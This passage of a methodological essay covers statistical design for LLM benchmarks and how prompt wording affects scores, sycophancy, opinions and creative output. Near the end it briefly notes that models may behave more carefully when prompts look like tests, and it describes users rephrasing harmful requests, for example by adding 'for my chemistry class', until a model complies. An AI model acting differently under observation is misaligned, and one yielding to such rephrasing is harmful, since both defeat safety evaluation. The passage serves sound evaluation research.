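A small pilot is good at finding the large sources of variance. Messing reports that one pilot led to the same broad advice as a run eight times its size, and that in simulations under his default assumptions the method always identified the most useful change to the design. A pilot needs replicates to estimate replicate noise, but two or three runs may be enough. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, two or three runs on half the problems predicted the between-problem share of variance in the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, and five runs lowered the error only to 0.08.

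The variant component is harder to estimate. Suppose a pilot for the example model crosses 50 items with 20 templates. The templates' true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, but with so few items, the interaction adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 points to each measured average. The estimate of the variant component would have a standard error of about 0.0007, seven times the component's true value of 0.0001. So the pilot could not distinguish templates that don't differ at all from templates whose true averages have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points.

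In a large study with only one template, variation between templates limits the precision of the result. It is therefore safer to use about 20 templates, whatever the pilot suggests. This cuts their contribution to the standard error to less than a quarter of what it would be with one template, and it requires no extra model calls if the items are spread over the templates.

### Tests on real data

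In Messing's Chatbot Arena test, three judges scored 4,676 matches under five wordings of their instructions. The average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording served as the true value. Coverage of the usual interval fell to 78%, while intervals that included all the components contained the true value at least 95% of the time. These intervals were wider than this test required because they also allow for new judges and wordings.

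An experiment on MMLU compared three ways to spend the same number of model calls. The first ran each question three times under a single template. The second ran as many questions as possible, once each, under a single template. The third followed the design study by adding questions until all 200 in the pool were used and then adding templates.

At larger budgets, the guided design had about half the error of the design that ran each question once with a single template. Much of this advantage comes from the small pool, because the single-template design ran out of questions after 200. A tester using the full benchmark of roughly 14,000 questions could keep adding new ones for much longer. The comparison with triple runs is more widely useful. Running each prompt three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design at every budget, so repeating identical prompts was a poor use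 of calls.

The drop in coverage on Chatbot Arena didn't recur on MMLU. The usual interval covered the true value 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets, and Messing reports no shortfall at larger ones. That is plausible, because the four templates' scores were close together.

One analysis of the AILuminate safety ratings calculated the error and cost of 360 designs. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight replicates would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the gain comes from the extra judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly notes that adding judges, but not items, reduces the error from judges that favour particular systems.

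### ReliableEval

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, start from the precision a tester wants. Let μ be a model's average score over all wordings that preserve the meaning, and μ_n its average over n random ones. The evaluation is reliable if

P( |μ_n − μ| > ε ) < δ,

and if the same holds for the variance of the scores across wordings. They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so the average should be within 1 point of the truth at least 90% of the time.

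Since nobody can run all possible wordings, the method uses a reference model to estimate the number required:

1. Run the reference model on 100 random versions of the prompts and treat the results as the truth.
2. For each n, draw subsets of n versions and measure how far their results are from those of all 100.
3. Choose the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of these distances is at most ε.
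4. Run every model on that many versions and publish the distribution of scores.

Lior and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. All five models' scores varied across wordings, and their distributions often overlapped too much to show which model was best. The number of wordings needed depended on both the benchmark and the model. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, so the number could be estimated on a cheaper model and used for a more expensive one, at least within that family.

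The method underestimates the number of versions needed for very sensitive models, because it draws the subsets from the same 100 versions that it treats as the truth. A subset of all 100 has zero error, so the answer can never exceed 100. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the third step should return about 14 versions when the correct number is 16. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it should return about 80 when the correct number is 385.

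The condition on the variance is also very weak at ε = 0.01. A standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even an estimate of zero would pass. A tester who cares about the variation itself should set a separate margin for the standard deviation. The definition covers only the choice of wordings, so an evaluation with 50 questions could count as reliable although its average might differ by many points on other questions of the same kind.

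### PromptEval

Some testers want the whole distribution of scores across templates, for example to see how a model does under the worst 5% of them. Running 100 templates on all of MMLU would take about 1.4 million calls. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, PromptEval, that needs only a small fraction of those calls.

PromptEval runs a random selection of template-item pairs, balanced so that each template and each item appears about equally often. It then fits the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory:

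P(item i is correct under template v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_v − β_i))),

where θ_v is higher for templates that work better and β_i is higher for harder items. The fitted model predicts the missing results. Each template's estimated score combines its observed results with the predictions for the items it didn't run, and sorting these scores gives the distribution.

A typical MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so 100 templates make 25,000 template-question pairs. With 200 calls, each template gets only two questions. A simple average would give every template a score of 0%, 50% or 100%, and the distribution of scores would look far too wide. PromptEval does better because it uses results from the other templates to estimate which questions are easy.

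Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMentry, for which they already had the complete results. Most versions of the method estimated the median accurately from 200 calls per task, while the 5th and 95th percentiles needed more. Versions that used a numerical description of each template's text generally did better than the basic Rasch model. On MMLU, PromptEval can estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates with as many model calls as two ordinary runs.

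"Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs" tested 15 open models under 100 MMLU templates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model under every template when scores were averaged over subjects, but within single subjects, the spread between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. That spread could come entirely from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. With an interaction component of 0.10 and 250 questions, the scores of templates that are equally good overall would have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best and worst of 100 would be about 10 points apart.

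The Rasch model assumes that a better template raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item. This is usually good enough for estimating template averages, but it leaves out interactions between template and item, so PromptEval's predictions can't be used to measure item consistency. Its percentiles also describe only the templates in the pool. If the generator wrote 100 similar templates, the 5th percentile is a poor guide to the performance a user who writes badly would get. For someone who needs only the average, spreading items over templates is simpler and requires no such model.

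### Reporting the best of many prompts

Developers often try several prompts and publish the best score. If K prompts are equally good and their scores differ only through noise with standard deviation σ, the expected inflation is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where the Z's are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The multiplier is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

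In practice, some of the best template's lead is usually real. Suppose the tester runs the example model on 500 items under 20 templates. The templates' true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the interaction adds noise of 1.41 points, so the measured averages have a standard deviation of 1.73 points. The best template should beat the average by about 1.87 × 1.73 = 3.2 points. Only a third of the variance is real, so we expect that lead to shrink to about 1.1 points on new items.

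*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of prediction. A language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the researchers compared the highest-scoring version's apparent advantage on the items used to choose it with its advantage on other items. Across nine settings and samples of 8 to 256 items, the real share of the apparent advantage was about as large as the noise implied.

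Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied automatic prompt search with 11 open models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The winning prompt's score on the items used to select it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. But the reference value is an average over the shortlisted prompts with nearly equal weights, so the gap partly reflects real differences between the prompts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For two prompts that score 40% and 30%, for example, the weights are 52.5% and 47.5%.

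Their other results give a better estimate of the part due to luck. They also chose the winning prompt on half the items and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. These scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the original figures. Luck probably accounts for slightly less than that difference, because choosing on half the items sometimes picks a worse prompt.

Messing calculated how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting 27 equally good versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The table gives the gain in Elo points, the units of the site's rating scale, for the matches in his data and for a projection to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch.

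| Who decides the matches | His data (median of 163 matches per model) | 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three judges and five wordings | 32 | 7 |

More votes remove most of the opportunity to gain points when the voters are human, but a gain of 41 points remains with one judge and one wording. That is enough to raise the expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. Averaging over judges and wordings protects the ranking only if the site chooses the judges and wordings and applies them to everyone.

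Developers can also gain an advantage without trying 27 versions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models under about 40 model-written prompts for each of 11 tasks. Most models' published scores were above their median across these prompts. The model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. This is an upper bound on the advantage, since a developer normally can't choose competitors' prompts.

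As with the maximum score across templates, the remedy is to test the chosen prompt on new items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends this even though the model learns nothing from the items, because the selection alone biases the score. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt often changed between evaluation conditions, especially on small budgets. It also found that choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which penalises uncertain scores, made the choice more robust where results varied a lot.

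### Comparing models

Two models should answer the same items under the same variants. The tester first subtracts one model's result from the other's for each combination of item and variant, then applies the design study to these differences:

SE² = D_item/N + D_variant/V + D_interaction/(NV),

where the D's are the variance components of the differences. If both models find the same items hard, D_item is small. When two models' scores have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to their correlation. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his own formula gives one half.) In Wang's HumanEval example, either pairing or averaging repeated answers alone would lower the smallest significant difference only to about 8 points.

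Pairing the variants is just as important in principle. If two models each run under a different template, and both have the example's variant component, the templates alone give the difference between their scores a standard error of 1.41 points, regardless of the number of items. This error disappears if both models run under the same template and it affects them equally.

But the same template often affects models differently. Mizrahi and colleagues found edits that helped one model and hurt another, and Maia Polo and colleagues found little consistency across models in which MMLU templates worked best. If a template's effects on the two models are unrelated, sharing it removes none of the 1.41 points. A fair comparison therefore needs to use the same templates for both models, and enough of them to average out these differences.

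Comparing many models raises the risk of false positives. Six models make 15 pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons before claiming a ranking.

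The top score on a leaderboard is also the highest of many, so luck inflates it even if every developer used just one prompt. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the tasks, ranking the models again and comparing the new winner's score on the sample with its original score. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimate for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified it was 0.90 points, more than the median improvement of 0.8 points when a new model took the lead in 2025. The method accounts only for the choice of tasks, so prompt wording would add further uncertainty.

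### Saying what the interval covers

An interval means little unless readers know which questions and wordings it covers. In the design with 500 items and four templates, the same data give four different standard errors:

| Questions | Wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 500 | These four | 0 |
| These 500 | All similar ones | 0.87 points |
| All similar ones | These four | 1.58 points |
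| All similar ones | All similar ones | 1.66 points |

The zero is correct because this model has no replicate noise and the tester has run every combination. With replicate noise, the top row would show only the variation between reruns. Some leaderboards publish intervals that cover only this variation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing found that such intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also included variation between tasks and harnesses separated none.

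The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this problem, AI 800-3, in February 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which can give narrower intervals if their additional assumptions hold.

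In the table above, NIST's two measures correspond to the rows with fixed wordings. The announcement divides the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, with no separate component for wording. If a tester entered different wordings as repeated trials, the inconsistency would combine wording with chance. A prompt-sensitivity study can still use NIST's distinction, but has to make the same choice for wordings as for questions. (NIST also sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about running automated tests, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.)

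The table below shows what a complete report could contain, using the example model and the design with 2,000 items spread over 20 templates.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | New questions of the same kind; any clear instruction that asks for a single letter |
| Variants | Full text of all 20 templates, fixed and dated before the first run |
| Generator | Name and version of the model that wrote 15 of them, its prompt and temperature; people wrote the other five |
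| Checks | Two people read every template and confirmed that it asked for the same task and answer format |
| Exclusions | Two further templates, rejected before the first run because they didn't ask for a letter; none removed afterwards |
| Scoring | Extraction rule and its code; share of replies without a readable answer, listed for each template |
| Replicates | Temperature and model version; second runs of 200 randomly chosen prompts, all with the same result |
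| Components | Items 0.10, variants 0.0001, interaction 0.10, with their uncertainty, from a separate crossed sample; scale: right or wrong answers |
| Result | 72.3%, with a 95% interval of 70.2 to 74.4% for the population above |
| Selection | Number of prompts tried in development, and whether the test items played any part in choosing among them |

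## Measuring wording effects where there is no correct answer

Some tests measure what a model tends to do, so they have no answer key. They may concern the model's opinions, the originality of its ideas, its willingness to help with harmful requests, or its sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The result is usually a rate, such as the share of replies that agree with the user. A tester can still run replicates, split the variance and count how often a reply changes between wordings, but can no longer check a variant by confirming that the correct answer is unchanged. A change of tone, which would be noise in a maths test, may also be the cause that the tester wants to study in a sycophancy test.

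### Deciding whether two wordings are equivalent

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) gave models 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each. One original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases is "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone who thinks free university would be fair but opposes it because of the cost to taxpayers could answer "no" to the original and "yes" to the paraphrase without contradiction. This paraphrase remained in the set after one of the researchers reviewed all of them and found that about 7% needed small corrections.

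A stricter check is to ask annotators whether a reasonable person could answer the two wordings differently. If they can describe such a person, the wordings are different questions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a looser check on four model-written rewordings of instructions for LLM judges. Three annotators rated whether each pair of prompts required the same evaluation task. This is better than text similarity alone (0.93 on average), but the two education questions would probably pass this check too. The rewordings also differed in the role they gave the judge and how they specified the output. Messing requires variants to measure the same thing and keep the same answer format, and a new role could easily make a judge stricter.

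Whether a change counts as noise also depends on the study's question. Lacalamita (2026) rewrote prompts for film recommendations and for a test of privacy bias, and found that grammatical rewrites hardly changed the output of three models, while stronger alterations, which included dialect, changed it more. Dialect is one more source of variation in a study of whether a recommender is reliable. But if researchers want to know whether speakers of a dialect get different recommendations, dialect is the cause they are studying, and averaging over it would hide its effect.

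### Varying the cue and its wording separately

The feature under study can be called the cue. To find its effect, a tester should write several wordings with the cue and several without it, then compare the difference between the two groups with the differences inside each group. Suppose a tester wants to know whether asking for reassurance makes a model agree more often, and gets these rates of agreement on the same items:

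| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 42% | 38% | 44% | 41% |
| Asks for reassurance | 58% | 63% | 55% | 60% | 59% |

The cue raises agreement by 18 points. Within the groups, the standard deviation between wordings is 3 points, so the standard error of the cue's effect is

SE = √(3²/4 + 3²/4) = 2.1 points.

With so few wordings, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 13 to 23 points for these items. A tester with only one wording of each kind could have found anything from 11 to 25 points and could not have told how much of that result came from the choice of words.

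The neutral group needs several wordings, just as the other group does. If the only neutral prompt happens to produce unusually little agreement, every cue will seem to increase agreement.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked questions about culture using a suitable grid of three tones and ten persona wordings. However, it measures prompt variance as the standard deviation over all 30 combinations, which merges the effects of tone and persona wording, although the same data would allow separate estimates. The study handles refusals well by treating a model's random variation as undefined when the model gives fewer than two valid replies across ten repeated runs. Counting it as zero would make a model that refused every time look perfectly stable.

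### Sycophancy and social cues

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested how social cues affect sycophancy in nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used three datasets from an existing benchmark, ELEPHANT:

- **Statements.** The model agrees or disagrees with 3,777 statements that contain an unsupported assumption. Agreement counts as sycophantic.
- **Advice.** The model replies freely to 3,027 requests for personal advice. A judge based on GPT-4 decides whether each reply endorses the user's view uncritically.
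- **Forum posts.** People describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. All the posts are ones where the forum's readers said yes, so a reply that clears the poster counts as sycophantic.

Each item appears in eight versions. The neutral version contains only the item and the instructions. Six others add a line in which the user is completely sure, is unsure, asks for reassurance, says that other people agree, is upset, or says that some people disagree. The last includes a request for the model to judge independently.

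The main measure is the share of pairs of versions that get different labels, which equals one minus pairwise agreement. With eight versions, it can't exceed 0.57. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.234 on the statements, slightly below the 0.25 that an item scores when its label changes under one of the eight versions. The measure ignores the direction of a change, so a model that becomes less sycophantic when asked for an independent judgement gets a higher sensitivity score. Huang and colleagues don't describe any repeated runs, so chance may also contribute to the score.

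The effects of single cues are more informative. The table shows the percentage-point change in the sycophancy rate from the neutral version. Huang and colleagues also wrote two paraphrases of each of three cues and ran them on a subset of the statements and forum posts, to check whether the effects depended on the particular sentence used.

| Items | Cue | Original sentence | Average of two paraphrases |
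|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 |
| Statements | Is upset | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Statements | Asks for independent judgement | −19.6 | −18.2 |
| Forum posts | Asks for reassurance | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Forum posts | Is upset | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Forum posts | Asks for independent judgement | −4.2 | −2.9 |

Five of the six effects keep their direction, but this is weak evidence with so few sentences. Even if the original and both paraphrases all had effects in the same direction, up to 63% of all possible wordings could have effects in the opposite direction, at 95% confidence. The published averages also don't show whether both paraphrases had effects in the same direction, because +19.8 could be the average of +39.6 and zero.

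The sizes of the effects are more convincing. The original and paraphrased results differ by only 0.9 to 2.6 points. If the original sentences are typical of their kind, this implies a standard deviation between wordings of about 1.4 points. Asking for reassurance has an effect at least ten times as large on both kinds of item, so a quirk of wording is unlikely to explain it. Being upset has an effect on the statements that is indistinguishable from zero, so the change in its direction means little. The drop of 3 to 4 points on the forum posts is less certain than the reassurance effect. These results all come from three sentences per cue for each kind of item, and one of the "upset" paraphrases also asks for help making sense of the situation, which is arguably another cue.

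The check also left the neutral version unchanged, which matters most for the statements. Their neutral prompt labels the text "Statement", while the reassurance prompt presents it as something the user wants to be right about. The 22 points therefore combine the effect of asking for reassurance with the effect of the user claiming the belief. Adding a baseline in which the user only says "I think this" would separate the two effects. The advice and forum prompts avoid this problem because their cues are added to otherwise identical text.

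Two of the scoring methods could produce misleading effects. In a check on 500 advice replies, the judge agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, excluding unclear cases. Disagreements were most common on replies that showed empathy without clearly endorsing the user's view. An upset user will probably get more of those replies, so the judge's errors could look like an effect of the cue. On the forum posts, a model that blamed every poster would get a perfect score. Adding posts where readers sided with the poster would show whether asking for independent judgement makes a model more accurate or just harsher.

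### Opinions

Alhetelah and Ahmad tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and LLaMA 3 70B at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini wrote both the questions and the paraphrases, and the models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For each question, the consistency rate is the share of a model's replies that match its most common one. DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude averaged about 90 to 91%, and the other two were somewhat lower. A model that flipped a coin between "Yes" and "No" for each of five paraphrases would average 69%, so the useful range of the scale is roughly 69% to 100%.

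The ranking is less clear when they use Cohen's kappa to compare each model's answers to the originals with its answers to the paraphrases:

| Model | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.638 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.307 |

Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model says "Yes" 90% of the time. Chance agreement is then 82%, and if the model changes its answer in 12.5% of cases, its kappa is 0.31. A model that says "Yes" and "No" equally often and changes its answer in 17% of cases gets a higher kappa, 0.66, although it is less stable. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 agreed with each other 92.9% of the time, which is what we would expect if both nearly always said "Yes". A study of opinions should therefore report the share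 of each answer next to any kappa.

Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that alignment and reasoning design matter more for stability than model size does. Their data can't establish this because the sizes of four of the five models are not public.

Models' answers to moral dilemmas also vary with wording. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five answers agreed. Choosing between two options at random would produce that much agreement 37.5% of the time, so the models were clearly not just guessing. But in about a quarter of cases, the answer to a single wording would be a poor guide to what they would choose.

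### Creative output

In open-ended tasks, a rewording can change the score by changing what the model includes in its answer. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe an alien creature. Three judge models counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry or means of movement, differed from those of animals on Earth. A feature the description didn't mention scored zero. The researchers wrote five rewordings of the baseline prompt by hand, then ran each rewording ten times per model and the baseline 30 times.

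Across the 15 pairs of the six wordings, the Spearman correlation between model rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Only one pair reached 0.9, the standard for stability that the researchers had set in advance. Qwen3.8 27B came third under one wording and ninth under another. A model's average score typically differed by 1.21 points between two wordings.

Chance explains part of this. Judging by how much the baseline scores varied between runs, two sets of ten runs would differ by about 0.6 points on average even if wording had no effect. Their rankings would also correlate slightly below 0.9, so most pairs were unlikely to meet the standard. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that sampling noise may have contributed.

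The rest seems to come from specific words. The table averages the published scores over the ten models.

| Wording | What to describe | Where it lives | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A creature | An alien planet | 4.1 |
| A | An organism | A planet other than Earth | 6.5 |
| B | A creature | Another planet | 4.3 |
| C | A living being that evolved there | A planet other than Earth | 5.5 |
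| D | A creature | An alien planet | 4.5 |
| E | A creature | An alien world | 4.3 |

The four prompts that say "creature" have averages within half a point of each other, although they use different verbs and D also asks how the creature lives. The two prompts with high averages, A and C, use a broader term and mention "a planet other than Earth". "Organism" includes plants and microbes, which have no legs or head, so it is closer to a cue for the departures that the benchmark counts than to a synonym for "creature". Because A and C changed both phrases, we can't tell which one mattered. Another prompt with "organism" and "an alien planet" would help to separate their effects.

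AlienBench also includes a prompt that explicitly asks for a creature as different from any on Earth as possible. This cue raised the average score by 5.2 points, from 4.1 to 9.3. The standard deviation between the six ordinary wordings is only about 0.9 points, so the cue had a much larger effect than rewording, though the cue itself was tested in just one wording. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models can follow a request for novelty, but much weaker evidence about which model is most novel without one.

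### Brand descriptions and a withdrawn result

Companies increasingly track how language models describe their brands. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for such audits, repeats the same query many times and notes that an audit using a single prompt can't measure how much answers vary with phrasing. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) used a larger design, with 20 brands, eight languages, three providers and 15 prompts. An automatic classifier rated the sentiment of 12,933 replies.

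An earlier version of the paper split the variance for three prompts that had been run up to five times in each combination of brand, language and provider. Repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 34.8% of the variance and differences between the prompts for only 0.3%. That version also recommended adding paraphrases before adding repeats. The current version withdraws this apparent comparison of phrasing and random variation. One prompt asked for a description of the brand, another for its strengths and weaknesses, and the third for a recommendation. These are different tasks, so the 0.3% doesn't measure the effect of phrasing.

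The small share also suggests a problem with the scoring. The three questions are so different that they should produce different replies, yet the average score hardly changed. The classifier rated 91.85% of all replies as exactly neutral, which left little variation in the scores for any prompt to affect.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the effect of language. In the full dataset, the language of the query accounted for 26.5% of the variance and the brand for 1.5%. When Żatuchin removed the English replies, language's share fell to 5.1%. English made up an eighth of the replies but 591 of the 668 negative ratings. The English replies may have been more critical, or the classifier may have been better at detecting criticism in English. The classifier was trained for sentiment on tweets in eight languages, and English was the only one of them in the study. Human ratings of the same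 replies could distinguish the two explanations.

### Behavioural tests written by models

When a model writes a behavioural test, it often chooses the situations as well as the words. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) made this approach popular with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to generate 154 datasets on subjects such as political views, sycophancy and the desire for power. Crowd workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels marking the answer that shows the behaviour. In these tests, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's view back to them.

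Agreement on the labels makes it likely that each question measures the intended behaviour, but it doesn't show that another generator would give the same overall rate. Suppose a target model misbehaves in 20% of strongly tempting situations and 2% of others. The measured rate is 7.4% if 30% of a generator's situations are strongly tempting and 12.8% if 60% are, although the target hasn't changed. Selection can raise the rate further, as in CAB, which kept the questions that drew the most biased answers.

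To separate the effects of wording and content, two generators should first reword the same fixed set of situations, so that any difference in the target's behaviour comes from the wording. Each generator should also create its own situations from the same instructions, which adds the effect of content. Running several targets on both sets, as in the crossed generator test, would show whether a generator's questions are unusually easy or hard for models related to it.

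Looking like a test is another cue that a tester can vary. Few users tell a model to reply only "AGREE" or "DISAGREE", and a model might behave more carefully when a prompt looks artificial. The tester can write each situation in a realistic style and in an obviously test-like style, with several wordings of each, and compare how often the model misbehaves. Realistic prompts tend to be longer and more detailed, so the tester must make sure that both styles present the same facts and the same temptation to misbehave.

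Repeating the same prompts does not replace testing different wordings. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collected eight replies to each of 200 prompts from four models and notes that extra replies reduce the random variation between replies to the same prompt, but not the variation across prompts. If a model always complies with 20 of 200 harmful requests and always refuses the rest, the standard error of its 10% compliance rate is 2.1 percentage points whether there is one reply per prompt or 100. Extra replies also can't show whether the model would still refuse a reworded request.

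A tester needs to run each rewording several times before interpreting the results. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a test of deception, rephrased its yes/no questions and found that strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answer throughout, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split. The study's confidence intervals allow for this variation, but without repeated runs of each wording, the near-even split could just reflect guessing.

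For harmful requests, the average over wordings may also be the wrong target. Someone who wants dangerous help can keep rephrasing until the model complies, so the share of requests that succeed under at least one wording is often more relevant. Like other worst-case scores, this share rises with the number of wordings, and one faulty variant can distort it. For example, adding "for my chemistry class" gives the model a new reason to help, and a vaguer request may get a harmless reply that a careless judge counts as compliance. The tester should check that each variant still asks for the same dangerous information and that the reply provides it.
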